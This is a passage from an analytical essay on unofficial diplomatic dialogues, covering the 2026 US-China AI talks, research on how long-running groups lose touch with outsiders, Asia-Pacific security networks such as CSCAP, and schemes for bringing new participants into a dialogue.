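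The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement or joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to restrictions on AI chips. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry and other agencies. Many regular participants in unofficial dialogues knew people in these offices.

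### The official talks resume in 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to establish an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Korea Times (2026) reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* that those two subjects took up most of the talks.

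*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the 2026 talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The wording shows that responsibility for the subject had moved from the national security officials and diplomats who led the 2024 talks to the US Treasury and Chinese trade officials. A participant who had kept every contact from 2024 could still have been talking to the wrong offices. Participants in either country can lose reach this way, without an election or anyone's fall from power.

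The leaders' September summit in Washington followed within days. It ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues note, but the two governments announced the standing dialogue and the incident line. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries use "artificial intelligence", so the leaders' new term, at least, did not come from the unofficial talks.

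Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said a new dialogue there would share methods for testing AI systems and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and resembles what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams announced in April 2024 about human oversight of AI-enabled weapons.

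There is no public evidence that either government consulted regular participants about the 2026 talks, though the participants tried to be heard. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua published a list of narrow topics on which the two countries could work, mainly technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, exercises based on invented crises, discussions of terms and risks, and ways of communicating about incidents. Two weeks later Xiao hosted a podcast, CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), in which three guests experienced in unofficial talks discussed, among other topics, whether such dialogue is merely talk. In June CISS published a long report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which mentions the presidents' agreement and then immediately introduces the centre's 14 rounds of dialogue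 with Brookings.

Two of Xiao's four topics, testing methods and a channel for incidents, were in the plans that Bessent described in November. The overlap is weaker evidence of influence because other specialists had similar ideas. Cai Cuihong proposed exchanges on both subjects two days after Xiao did. China Daily reported that at a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for much the same from the November meeting. Officials could have got the ideas from any of these people or thought of them independently. A proposal that only one dialogue had made, and that kept its distinctive wording, would be much easier to trace.

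Private consultation is still possible, and seems likely on the Chinese side, where a former vice foreign minister chairs the centre that runs the dialogue. Several American participants also had recent information to offer. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins and New America, told NPR in September that she had attended several substantive unofficial discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. But most participants in unofficial AI dialogues have been foreign policy and military specialists, according to China-US Focus, and such people usually have few contacts at the Treasury. The best-connected regulars for the September talks may have been the economists and trade specialists in the National Committee's digital economy series, where AI is only one item on the agenda.

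## How a core group becomes a closed club: evidence from the Asia-Pacific

When a dialogue's members are losing touch with their governments, the organisers can invite people with newer contacts. In long-running groups they often don't, even though nobody has decided to shut others out. Existing members suggest many of the newcomers, and they recommend people they know and get on with. Members who already have friends in the room feel less need to talk to people elsewhere. Members also learn which subjects spoil a meeting, and when the organisers have to drop someone, they can easily choose the person who keeps raising those subjects.

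These habits reinforce each other. Suppose six of a group's 20 members are willing to ask awkward questions, and each has a 60% chance of returning for the next round, compared with 85% for everyone else. If the organisers fill the empty seats from a wider pool in which 30% of people are equally willing, the awkward questioners' share of the group falls from 30% to about 16% after five rounds and settles near 14%. If members nominate the newcomers, and the newcomers therefore resemble the group that has just met, the share falls to 10% after five rounds and below 3%, or less than one person, after ten. The return rates are invented, but the group in this example replaces at least 15% of its members every round and still loses nearly all its awkward questioners, so a return rate alone can't show whether a group is closing.

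### Fifty teams of engineers

The best-known study of how stable groups lose touch with outsiders is about industrial research. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1982, examined 50 project teams at a large American company's research facility. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers and scientists listed everyone they had discussed work with. Nine senior managers separately rated the teams they knew. Katz measured each team's age as its current members' average time on the team, which ranged from a few months to almost 13 years.

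Performance was highest in teams with an average tenure of two to four years, and lower in the newest teams and those past five years. Members of the longest-tenured teams also talked less to each other, to the company's other divisions and to professionals outside the company, although their contact with the rest of the laboratory was much the same. Managers rated all ten of these teams average or below average.

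The oldest teams do not seem to have had weaker engineers. When the company later introduced a promotion ladder for technical excellence, it promoted 19% of the people who had been in the oldest teams and 12% of those from teams of intermediate age. Once Katz controlled for team tenure, the members' ages and years with the company did not help explain performance.

How much contact people had with outsiders depended more on the age of their team than on how long they had been in it. Members of older teams had less, and newcomers had about as much as veterans in the same team. If dialogues work the same way, two newcomers to a group of 25 may pick up its habits before they can change them.

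Katz compared different teams at one time rather than following them as they aged, so the study can't prove that age caused the decline. Old teams may, for instance, attract people who expect to fit in. Katz argued that the loss of communication accounted for the poorer performance, because tenure had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for communication. But that test split the sample into sets of 12, 21 and 17 teams, which are too small to detect anything but a large effect.

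In *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, Katz and Allen (1980) described how a team that has been together for years may come to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field, and stop considering that outsiders might have important new ideas. Engineers themselves saw this attitude as a problem.

Katz's next study, *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses* (1983), made the decline look less inevitable. It covered 71 teams in ten organisations. Twenty-five had an average tenure of five years or more, and many of these performed as well as younger teams. The more successful old teams had managers who dealt with conflicts, monitored progress and insisted on high standards. Challenging work was associated with better performance in younger teams but not in old ones. However, the performance ratings may hide some decline, because senior managers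 judged each team against what they expected of it and may have expected less of old teams.

Later research suggests that the best mixture depends on what a team is for. *Team formation and team performance* (2022) found that scientific papers gained the most citations in the long run when about 30% of the collaboration in a team was new and 70% was repeated. But *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (2020) linked fresh teams to more original work that influenced more fields, and found that new people mattered more than new pairings. *Team tenure and team performance*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues, distinguished additive tenure, which combines the members' individual tenures, from collective tenure, the time they have spent together. Additive tenure predicted performance better, which suggests that experience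 may matter more than familiarity.

### From laboratories to dialogues

Katz's five-year threshold can be converted into a return rate. If a group stays the same size and every member has the same chance r of returning for the next round, the average time since joining eventually settles at r/(1 − r) times the interval between rounds.

| Return rate | Average tenure with one round a year | With two rounds a year |
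|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 9 years | 4.5 years |

Average tenure would pass five years at a return rate of about 83% in a dialogue that meets once a year, and about 91% in one that meets twice a year. The American side of the National Committee's digital economy dialogue was already close in October 2025. Five of its eight delegates dated from the first round, so its average was about four years even if the other three were new. The scientists' series, IDAIS, was only 21 months old when it met in Shanghai in 2025, so its average was far below five years.

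Engineers on the same project see each other most working days, but members of a dialogue may spend only six days a year together. If groups close because of the hours their members spend together, a dialogue would need many decades to become like one of Katz's old teams. But a dialogue could close as quickly as a laboratory team if the cause is that members' knowledge and contacts go out of date. The security networks of the Asia-Pacific have lasted long enough to give some indication of which explanation fits better.

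### What the Asian networks gained from familiar faces

Southeast Asian think tanks formed a network, the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS), in 1984. From 1993, representatives of the institutes met the foreign ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) every year. Their recommendations helped create the ASEAN Regional Forum, an official body in which governments from across the Asia-Pacific discuss security. The institutes also helped found CSCAP. By 2010 CSCAP had 21 member committees and around 1,000 individual members, according to Ball and Kwa, and it had made advising the Regional Forum its main task.

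Herman Kraft, a political scientist in the Philippines, described the benefits of unofficial meetings in a 2000 article that Ball and Kwa reprint. The meetings gave governments cover for quiet exchanges, got people used to regional cooperation and let participants form personal relationships. Kraft considered the relationships especially valuable because "personal bonds underlie positive relations between governments" in the region. People who had met at several conferences could talk usefully even while their governments were quarrelling.

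CSCAP's clearest success was helping the Regional Forum define preventive diplomacy, which took several years. The term broadly means acting early to keep disputes from turning into armed conflict. In 1995 the Forum had made it the second of three stages of work, after building confidence and before eventually resolving conflicts, but the governments could not agree on a definition. A CSCAP working group held its tenth meeting in Bangkok in early 1999, finishing the day before officials opened their own meeting on confidence building in the same city. Most of the officials attended both. The working group agreed on a definition and a list of principles and passed them to the official meeting. In 2001 the Regional Forum adopted a working definition and principles that the group had developed.

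The ten meetings probably helped, but so did the timing. In October 2007 another CSCAP group met just once, in Brunei, again alongside an official meeting. It suggested that the Regional Forum write a statement of its aims for 2020, with specific benchmarks, and the ministers adopted such a statement in July 2009. Not all of the group's members were new to the subject, however. Ralph Cossa, an American specialist, had worked on CSCAP's preventive diplomacy projects from the beginning.

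### Complaints about an exclusive club

By the early 2000s, supporters of these networks were complaining about who attended them. One was Brian Job of the University of British Columbia, in a 2003 chapter that Ball and Kwa also reprint. Job listed the creation of a core group of policy elites as one of the six benefits of unofficial talks. But he reported that outsiders had come to see the networks as "exclusive clubs", that critics accused them of "rehearsing the same topics", and that many national representatives had held their roles "for decades".

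CSCAP was only ten years old in 2003, so Job must have been thinking of the wider circle of Asia-Pacific meetings, some of which had begun in the 1960s. He gave no names or attendance figures showing how common such long service was. He regarded it as partly generational. The participants had risen under governments that built new states after colonial rule, and more populist and democratic leaders were now replacing those governments. Participants could therefore stay in the dialogue while the people who had once listened to them lost power.

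Kraft had similarly complained three years earlier that organisers invited the same people to meeting after meeting and left others out. Participants with similar training and a common jargon could be accused of "group-think".

Gatekeeping was only part of the reason. Kraft found that many non-governmental organisations hesitated to accept ASEAN-ISIS's invitations because they feared their presence would make an unchanged agenda look legitimate. Some of the institutes also struggled to attract young scholars or lost existing staff. An organiser who finds few willing newcomers will keep inviting the old members, and the attendance list will look the same as if the group had turned newcomers away.

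CSCAP's leaders came to share the concern. In May 2008 Jim Veitch, the retiring non-ASEAN co-chair, wrote that "we urgently need a new generation to join us" so that the older members could hand over the vision and the work. He wanted to combine the experience of existing members with the enthusiasm of new ones. A review that CSCAP's steering committee adopted in June 2009 told the national committees to bring in younger security professionals and proposed time limits for study groups. Veitch had good reason to be positive as he left, so his appeal is good evidence that the group was ageing, but weaker evidence that ageing had made CSCAP less useful.

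Organisers may also have a practical reason to prefer experienced participants. *The point is to not be diplomatic* (Berezhnova, 2022), a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University, drew on 18 interviews with members of Asia-Pacific networks. It concluded that participants switch between acting like diplomats and acting in ways a diplomat could not, and that they rely on a good deal of tacit knowledge to do so. A newcomer has to learn when a blunt question will stop the conversation.

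The thesis compares participants from diplomatic backgrounds with those from other backgrounds, not veterans with newcomers, so it is better evidence of what newcomers must learn than of whether veterans keep them out. Berezhnova found interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others. This is a sensible way to reach a private network, but dialogues recruit members in a similar way, and the method is likely to miss people whom nobody recommends.

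### The autonomy dilemma

An unofficial group gains influence by staying close to governments, but the closer it stays, the less freely it can criticise them or suggest something they dislike. Kraft called this the autonomy dilemma. It is hard to escape in Asia, where people regard some link to government as part of what makes a meeting Track 2 (Taylor, Milner and Ball, 2006, *Track 2 Diplomacy in Asia*). The link may be an official who attends in a private capacity or a regular arrangement for reporting results.

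Kraft gave an example from 1997. Hun Sen seized full power in Cambodia shortly before the country was due to join ASEAN, and some members of ASEAN-ISIS drafted a statement criticising the coup. Other members objected that it would break ASEAN's rule against interfering in a country's internal affairs. Copies reached some foreign ministers, but the network never issued the statement.

Government funding added to the pressure. When CSCAP was new, Desmond Ball, one of its Australian leaders, warned that some governments tied their funding to their control over their national committees, so the committees that followed the official line most closely would tend to be the strongest. A regular CSCAP participant told Job that officials at its meetings would say they were giving a personal view and then repeat government policy. It caused some confusion if an official actually gave a personal view.

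Long-serving members could make the dilemma worse. Someone who has spent 20 years building access to a ministry has more to lose from annoying it than a visiting academic does. Members also learn from experience what officials will reject, and may stop suggesting it without being told to. Sheldon Simon, an American political scientist who assessed CSCAP in 2002, noticed that its specialists tended to limit their ideas to what they thought governments would accept. But Simon did not compare veterans with newcomers, so the tendency may have had nothing to do with length of service.

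CSCAP's founders expected older members to speak more freely. According to *CSCAP and Regional Stability* by Huisken, the editor of CSCAP's annual security outlook, the council first sought people who had finished successful careers in government, academia, business, the military and the media. They were knowledgeable and well connected, and no longer had an employer to please. A retired ambassador can say things that would prevent a serving one from being promoted. But the retired ambassador's institute may still need government money, and the ambassador may still want access to ministers.

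Kraft traced ASEAN-ISIS's loss of independence partly to its newer member institutes, so the Cambodian case does not fit the idea that veterans are to blame. Some of the newer institutes were government agencies and acted as such. Admitting them opened the network to more of Southeast Asia but made it less able to criticise governments. Whether newcomers make a group more independent depends on who pays them and who chose them.

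### Governments that did not want bolder proposals

A group with different members might not have achieved more, though the complaints about closed clubs assume it would have. Job himself gave a reason for doubt in a 2009 postscript with Avery Poole, which Ball and Kwa include. By then most governments in the Regional Forum "simply" did not want official or unofficial bodies to advance its work on preventive diplomacy. CSCAP could do little more than send memoranda and hope that officials in the capitals would act on them. If the recipients did not want bolder proposals, younger authors would have had the same difficulty.

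CSCAP also avoided some subjects because a government objected, not because long-standing members were being polite to each other. China made it a condition of joining that CSCAP would never discuss Taiwan or relations across the Taiwan Strait, and it also opposed discussion of the South China Sea. Yet China supported a separate series of workshops on the South China Sea that Indonesia organised with Canadian money. The subject could therefore be discussed unofficially, but a government had kept it out of CSCAP, and new members would have faced the same restriction.

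The political scientist David Capie argued that unofficial talks affect policy only under particular conditions. Job and Poole used this argument to explain why the networks were so influential in the mid-1990s. The Cold War had ended, economies were growing fast, and governments wanted regional institutions to supplement their existing alliances. A small set of officials and scholars who knew each other well had proposals ready. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the politics that followed removed many of these conditions, and they did not return.

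On Capie's account, the same people could be influential in 1994 and ignored in 2004 without having become less able or more cliquish. But a theory of closure would also predict a decline over those years, because the founders' friends in government were retiring, so the timing alone can't show which explanation is right. It would help to compare national committees that replaced their members at different speeds while dealing with the same Regional Forum, but nobody has published the attendance records needed.

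CSCAP devoted at least a third of its work to "non-traditional" security, such as disasters, trafficking, disease and climate change. Governments were much more willing to discuss these than preventive diplomacy, and Simon later judged that these subjects had given the Regional Forum new life. The same network, whatever the faults of its membership, got further where governments were willing, which lends some support to Job and Poole's explanation.

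The financial crisis is the critics' strongest evidence. Kraft judged that ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP were unprepared for its effects on people's security because they thought mainly about the security of states. Groups outside their circle had been asking more relevant questions. In March 1997, about three months before the crisis began, activists and scholars met in Bangkok to discuss how inequality, environmental damage and exclusion from politics contributed to conflict. Including some of them might have broadened CSCAP's thinking, which Kwa later recommended when he warned about the limits of its shared language.

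But these outsiders had little influence on governments either. Kraft noted that they could speak freely but had no audience both able and willing to act on what they said. Their coalitions were also short-lived, because groups devoted to different causes could not agree on priorities. Adding them to CSCAP would have exposed officials to more ideas, but only if the officials kept attending.

Job and Poole described how, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, governments drew a few trusted experts from universities and think tanks into closed official meetings on terrorism. In their account, officials avoided the unofficial meetings on the same subject because those were inclusive and participants could not discuss secret information. A group gains nothing from opening up if doing so doubles its chance of producing a useful idea but halves the chance that an official hears it.

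Newcomers could also work outside the old networks, so the region's unofficial diplomacy could renew itself even if CSCAP did not. The inventory that Job and Poole used listed 38 unofficial multilateral meetings on Asia-Pacific security in 1999 and 270 in 2006. Part of the rise may come from uneven counting, since only four of the 17 annual meetings listed for the first half of 2005 had appeared consistently over the previous five years. Still, Job and Poole saw a younger and more diverse generation at work, often in new research centres and in temporary groups set up to address a single problem.

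The new meetings were not necessarily freer. In 2006, between 20 and 25% of the events listed as unofficial looked closer to official ones, because governments sponsored them, set the agenda or supplied most of the participants. Kraft found in 2009 that CSCAP, too, had responded to its difficulties by working more closely with the Regional Forum. This gave its reports a better chance of reaching officials but increased the dependence that had limited its proposals.

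### A dialogue with serving officials

Susan Shirk, an American specialist on China, founded the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue in 1993, the same year CSCAP began, to bring together participants from the United States, China, Japan, Russia and both Koreas. Its mix of participants differs from CSCAP's. It is a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which foreign ministry officials, defence officials and uniformed officers sit with academics. Shortly before the dialogue's 32nd meeting, in Tokyo, Haggard (2024) wrote in *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue* that a subgroup of current and retired generals was due to discuss subjects including artificial intelligence in defence.

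Serving officials bring some renewal without any effort by the organisers. Foreign ministries and armed forces move people between posts, so the person who covers Northeast Asia this year will probably have a different job in a few years. When the successor attends, the dialogue gains a current contact, and the organisers don't have to offend a long-standing participant by dropping them. The academics can remember what happened at earlier meetings. Haggard does not report how often individuals return, so this advantage is only inferred from the dialogue's design.

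The mixture also leads to arguments within delegations. Haggard found that some of the more interesting exchanges were disagreements between members of the same delegation. An academic can challenge an official from the same country in front of the other side, and the official has to answer. This makes it harder for a group to settle into a comfortable consensus, even if many members know each other well.

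From 2003 to 2008 the dialogue came close to becoming official. The same six countries were holding the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the dialogue gave their governments somewhere to meet between rounds, a role few unofficial groups ever have. Haggard recalls that the line between the two sometimes blurred. This closeness to governments also made the dialogue's prospects depend on them, and the hope of turning it into a permanent forum ended when the official talks collapsed in 2008.

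North Korea has not attended the dialogue since the period of the six-party talks. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the dialogue has relied more on Russian academics because officials are harder to get. Haggard argues that governments would not keep returning to a useless forum. Their continued attendance is reasonable evidence that they get something from it, but Haggard is a research director at the institute that runs the dialogue, and governments may also attend to avoid being absent.

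CSCAP has had the same trouble with North Korea. Pyongyang is still a member, but nearly all of its unofficial contacts in the region have stagnated since the pandemic, according to RSIS's *Revitalising ASEAN Diplomacy* (2025), by Gordon Kang and Kwa Chong Guan. One network gives seats to serving officials and the other relies mainly on scholars and former officials, but neither kept North Korea attending. The government's decision to stay away evidently mattered more than how either network chose participants.

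Recent assessments of CSCAP are sober. In *Maintaining credibility, relevance of the 'Council' in Asia Pacific*, written as CSCAP returned to meeting in person in Jakarta, Mantong (2022) called the participation of key individuals and academic elites CSCAP's main strength, but thought it had struggled for a decade or two to show that it still affected security policy. Huisken also considered its future role an open question, and mainly blamed ASEAN's official bodies for the region's missed opportunities.

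Kang and Kwa also think the cause lies mainly with ASEAN and its governments. They want the unofficial networks to plan for the medium to long term, feed their findings into official talks, and dissolve and rebuild their arrangements as circumstances change. They suggest that CSCAP could provide a place for Myanmar's opposition groups, since only the military rulers represent the country in ASEAN's official meetings. The opposition would bring people and information that the old core lacks, but Kang and Kwa caution that such talks cannot replace decisions by governments.

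## Bringing in new participants without losing the core

Organisers who decide to let new people in must also choose which participants to replace. Two dialogues that replace the same number of people each round can be very different after a few years, depending on whom they replace.

### Three ways to change four seats

Suppose each side has 12 seats and gives four of them to new people at every round, and nobody who leaves comes back. The organisers could do this in any of these ways:

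- Guest seats: eight members on each side stay permanently, and four guests come once each.
- Random departures: any four of the 12 leave, however long they have served.
- Fixed terms: everyone serves three rounds, and four terms on each side end every time. To start the cycle, some of the founders serve only one or two rounds.

These schemes score the same on the usual measures. In each, the return rate is 67%, and 64 of the 144 cross-border pairs (44%) met at the previous round. Over six rounds, 32 people per side attend and 544 different cross-border pairs meet at least once. The schemes differ in who gets the repeat meetings. In the table, the figures for random departures are averages.

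| By round six | Guest seats | Random departures | Fixed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders still attending, per side | 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| People per side who have attended at least twice | 8 | 19 | 24 |
| Cross-border pairs who have met at least twice | 64 | 206 | 256 |
| Pairs in the room with three or more earlier meetings | 64 | 13 | 0 |

Guest seats confine all repeat meetings to the same 64 pairs, who have met five times before round six. If frankness takes years to develop, as it did in the Dartmouth task forces, this scheme gives it the best chance. It also carries the greatest risk of closure, because the permanent members' length of service rises without limit and a guest who attends once can hardly change how they work.

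With fixed terms, three times as many people on each side attend a second meeting, and each of them can brief different officials at home. But no pair ever starts a round having met more than twice before, and nobody at round six attended the first three rounds. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams took three rounds to work on their first definitions, which would just have fitted into one term, but none of the people who exchanged the early memos would still have been taking part.

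Under both guest seats and fixed terms, a third of the participants at each meeting know they won't be back, so they have the least to lose by leaking. Members finishing a term pose a greater risk than guests because they have heard three rounds of confidences rather than one. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting former members return after a gap.

Each side could also combine four permanent members, six people on three-round terms and two guests, which would still change four seats a round. By round six, 16 pairs would have met five times before, and 16 people per side would have attended at least twice. Whether this mixture is better depends on how much a pair's sixth meeting is worth compared with another pair's second, which nobody has measured.

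### Research on newcomers in teams

A person can be new to a field or new only to a group, and the difference matters when organisers recruit. In *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance*, Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues (2005) distinguished these two kinds of newcomer using data on 2,258 Broadway musicals from 1877 to 1990 and nearly 89,000 papers in social psychology, economics, ecology and astronomy.

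Their model builds a team one person at a time. With probability p, the next member is an incumbent, meaning someone who has already worked in the field. If the team already includes an incumbent, the model picks the next incumbent from the past collaborators of one on the team with probability q. A high p produces experienced teams, and a high q produces teams of people who keep working together. For Broadway, p was 0.52 and q was 0.77.

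To see whether this affected the quality of the work, they compared scientific journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. In social psychology, economics and ecology, journals with a higher impact factor had more incumbents but less repetition of old partnerships. At the highest-ranked of the seven psychology journals, p was 0.56 and q was 0.74. At the lowest-ranked, p was 0.26, and authors repeated past collaborations more than the model could reproduce even with q at its maximum of 1. Astronomy showed no such relationship. These are correlations across seven to ten journals in each of the three fields, and the performance test did not include the musicals.

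The result suggests that a dialogue should recruit people who have experience elsewhere but have not worked with its group. Fu Ying was such a recruit when she came to the scientists' series, IDAIS, from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. People like her know the rules and bring contacts from outside the group. But recruiting only them would worsen the overlap between AI dialogues, because the same few specialists would move from one series to another.

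*Learning From Others, Together* (Uribe and Wang, 2014) summarises a Broadway study by Uzzi and Spiro, which found that creative success depended heavily on both cohesion within a team and its members' past work with outsiders. Uribe and Wang themselves studied national football squads, whose players belong to different clubs and reassemble for the national team. A dialogue works more like one of these squads than like a laboratory.

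Two later studies of fresh teams, whose members had not worked together before, reached different answers partly because they measured success differently. *Team formation and team performance* counted citations to more than 43 million papers. Teams did best when about 30% of their pairs of members had not worked together before, but the advantage was small. Going by the study's coefficients, such a team gets about 3% more citations over ten years than one whose members have all worked together before, and a team of complete strangers gets about 14% fewer. The best proportion of new pairs varied from 9% in mathematics to 46% in history.

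The 30% figure holds only for teams of fewer than ten authors. In larger teams, citations rose steadily with the share of new pairs. A dialogue of 24 people is well above that size, so its organisers have no good reason to aim for 30%. In the 12-seat example, 56% of the cross-border pairs are new in each round under every scheme.

*The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* looked at originality in 482,566 physics papers. It counted a paper as original if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on. By this measure, fresh teams produced more original papers, and their advantage grew with team size. They were cited about as often as older teams with similar publication records. Teams whose members were earlier in their careers also produced more original papers, and *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports a similar association for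 teams with many beginners. The cause may run the other way, since a scientist with an unusual idea may look for new people to work on it.

The study closest in form to a dialogue, *Collaboration Signatures* (Zhu, Mysore and Sarrafzadeh, 2026), examines recurring meetings. It analysed 45,426 online meetings at a large technology company and linked many of them into 6,065 continuing collaborations. About three quarters of the people at a meeting had attended the previous one, whether or not the main subject had changed. This figure is high partly because the method linked two meetings only if their participants overlapped considerably.

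Zhu and colleagues found that when the subject changed between meetings, 33% of newcomers had previously worked mainly on the new subject and 24% on the old one, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. People who attended both meetings showed no such leaning. The company was therefore bringing in people with expertise in the new subject while keeping most of the group. But they did not measure whether these meetings achieved anything, and a typical meeting had four participants and lasted half an hour.

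Co-authors also differ from rivals in that they choose to work together and want the same paper to succeed. Fisher and colleagues list the usual aims of a dialogue as understanding, respect, empathy, trust and joint problem-solving, and original ideas are of limited use if participants won't say what worries their governments. An indiscreet delegate can do more lasting harm than a weak co-author, by making everyone else more guarded for years. The studies of teams also count two friends from the same institute the same way as two people from opposite sides. Their results probably apply better to dialogues that mainly produce proposals than to those that mainly build relationships.

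### Guests, successors and study groups

The simplest way to add expertise is to invite guests for a particular topic. The four signatories from Chinese business at the Beijing round of IDAIS were in effect such guests, since only one of them signed again. A guest can correct the regulars' mistakes immediately, but someone else has to follow up on what the guest said. It makes sense to give that job to a named member, and to offer a longer term to guests who prove useful.

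When an important member is leaving, the organisers can invite the successor to that member's last round. The chief executive of the AI company Zhipu attended IDAIS in Beijing, and its chief scientist replaced him at the next round. If both had attended in Beijing, the chief executive could have introduced the chief scientist to the other participants and explained which subjects needed care.

Overlap greatly increases the number of familiar pairs. If four people are leaving each 12-seat side and each brings a successor to watch the last round, all 144 cross-side pairs at the next round will have met. But the last round will have had 32 people in the room instead of 24, and members may say less in front of eight observers. Most organisers would do better to reserve overlap for the one or two people whose relationships matter most.

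The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists in nuclear arms control, achieves some of the same continuity through the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), which has long been at its centre. The Deep Cuts Project's *Senior Deep Cuts Commission* lists among the members three researchers who have left IFSH for other institutes, Alexander Graef, Barbara Kunz and Oliver Meier, and two who are still there. The institute's newer staff can therefore learn from its former staff. The disadvantage is that one institute's past and present employees fill five seats.

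When a study group has an end date, membership ends with the work, so organisers do not have to tell anyone they are no longer needed. CSCAP's short-lived study groups work this way. But its energy group drew on the usual security specialists, which showed that an end date brings fresh thinking only if organisers recruit differently for the next group.

Study groups can also be a trial for prospective regulars. Dong Ting, for example, joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue through its terminology group. A newcomer who has drafted definitions with the other side for several months arrives at the full meeting with something to offer. Joining a study group is also easier than starting at a plenary session with two dozen people who already know each other.

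### A secretariat that keeps the record

A permanent secretariat can keep the texts, the attendance lists and a record of the proposals the group dropped, no matter who leaves. Pugwash's international secretariat does this kind of work across many meetings, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has done it for the American side of the digital economy dialogue.

Zhu and colleagues give some idea of how much a secretariat could preserve. They built a profile of each collaboration from its agendas and from how people spoke, then tested how much of it they could predict from the subject and the same participants' behaviour in other meetings. The rest, about 34%, was specific to the collaboration. This share was higher for how unequally people divided the speaking time (39%) than for how varied their vocabulary was (24%). A secretariat probably can't pass on how two old acquaintances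 disagree, though it can pass on rules such as a five-minute limit on speaking.

Malis found similar evidence in official diplomacy, where a change of ambassador did harm even though the embassy kept its other staff and its files. Records may also cause arguments if only one side keeps them, because the other side has no way to challenge a claim about what happened three years ago. When institutes from both countries run a dialogue together, they need a short record that both have approved and that omits the confidential explanations.

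### Young leaders' programmes

The security networks of the Asia-Pacific have relied heavily on programmes for younger people. Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, started its Young Leaders programme in 2004. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* explains that a new generation was taking over in the region and questioning many old assumptions. A Japan Times column by someone who had worked under Ralph Cossa, then the institute's president, traces the programme to a chance conversation in Tokyo. A young woman who was serving Cossa coffee before a meeting, and who would normally have left before the discussion began, turned out to have a doctorate and to understand the issues better than many of the senior professionals.

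The programme had more than 350 alumni after six years, and Pacific Forum's *Next-Generation* now puts the number at several thousand. Its members attend senior policy discussions, including CSCAP's general conferences and the Asia-Pacific Roundtable, a large annual conference in Kuala Lumpur. According to Pacific Forum's *Young Leaders FAQs*, there may be 20 meetings a year, but most members attend no more than one or two. The organisers try to give everyone a turn.

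Sharing the places in this way introduces many people to unofficial diplomacy, but few of them will meet the same senior participants often enough to know them well. Members also lose their eligibility at 36. They may then qualify as senior participants if they have significant experience and others regard them as experts, but a capable 36-year-old may need another ten years to reach that standing. Applicants whose employers can pay for the trip also sometimes have an advantage in selection.

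It is difficult to arrive at a large conference where most people seem to know each other. About 300 people attended the 33rd Roundtable, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Track Two Diplomacy for the New Era of Strategic Competition* describes long-term participants resuming conversations from earlier years. Australia's CSCAP committee supported five early-career researchers at the Roundtable, and CSCAP held its own annual meeting immediately afterwards.

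Newcomers to the 38th Roundtable could first take a class on unofficial diplomacy. Breed recalls in *Asia Pacific Roundtable a chance to connect and represent* that making friends in the class made it less nerve-racking to enter a hall full of strangers, and says that many of those friends have stayed in touch. A dialogue could copy this with little effort. In the 12-seat example, if the four newcomers on each side spent a day together before the round, they would form 16 familiar pairs across the two sides, raising the share of such pairs from 44% to 56%.

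### Do the alumni become regulars?

Pacific Forum's rules allow participants in its youth programme to move up to the senior meetings, but its published figures count alumni without showing how many have done so. A rough check of such moves is possible for Deep Cuts. In March 2021, the Russian International Affairs Council's *Young Deep Cuts Commission* invited applications for a junior branch of 12 students and people starting their careers. IFSH's *The Deep Cuts Project introduces its new young commission* says the branch would help its members build a network with each other and with the senior commissioners.

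IFSH's *First Young Deep Cuts Policy Brief out now* and *New Young Deep Cuts Policy Brief* together name 11 young commissioners. None of them is among the two dozen people on the senior roster, which Deep Cuts updated after June 2025, more than four years after the call for applications. The two new senior commission members announced in Deep Cuts Project's *Hans Kristensen and Barbara Kunz join the Deep Cuts Commission* were both established experts.

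Four years may be too short for someone who started as a master's student to become a senior commissioner. Two current senior commissioners attended training programmes earlier in their careers. Anastasia Malygina went to a summer school on international security in Moscow in 2007, and Graef was a fellow of an academy for arms control negotiators. These cases show that trainees can become senior commissioners, but not that the programmes caused it, since an ambitious young specialist would probably have applied for both the training and the later role.

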